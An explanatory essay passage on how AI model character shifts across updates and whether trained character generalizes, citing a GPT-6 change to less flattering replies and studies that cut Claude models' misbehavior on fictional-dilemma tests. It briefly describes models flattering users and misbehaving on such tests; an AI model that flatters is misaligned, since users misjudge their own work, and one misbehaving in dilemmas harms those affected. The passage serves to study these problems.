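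Updates change a model's manner as well as its ability. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's responses in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applied only to people on the free plan or the lower-cost Go plan and to those who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old GPT-6 until they reached their message limit, after which ChatGPT could switch them to a model with the new manner. A subscriber who got warm praise for one draft and, after the switch, a curt reply to the next might conclude that the second draft was worse.

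Users also have little time to get to know a model. Releasebot lists GPT-5.6 Sol as arriving in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, and scheduled to leave ordinary chat on December 23, less than six months later. A published description of character could help, because it can stay in force when the model changes. OpenAI tests its models against the Spec and reports that compliance has improved over time, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies.

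Recent studies have had mixed results on whether developers can train a character that holds across situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test, but not on separate audits.

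In December 2026, Lindsey, one of the three researchers who set out the persona selection model, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who reported that some methods carried over but the most obvious one, practicing on cases that resemble the test, did not. If developers usually train on the failures they have already found, one would expect narrow changes.

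A habit that tests well on one kind of task may not carry over to others. Suppose a developer trains a model to flag doubtful answers to medical questions, and it does so reliably on new medical questions. Users who come to trust this habit will also rely on it for contracts and spreadsheets, where the model may flag nothing. Before encouraging users to rely on such a habit, the developer should test it on kinds of task absent from training and late in long conversations, and repeat the tests for every version users might get. The tests should also count the wrong answers the model leaves unflagged, since a habit can carry over to new tasks and still miss most of the errors there.
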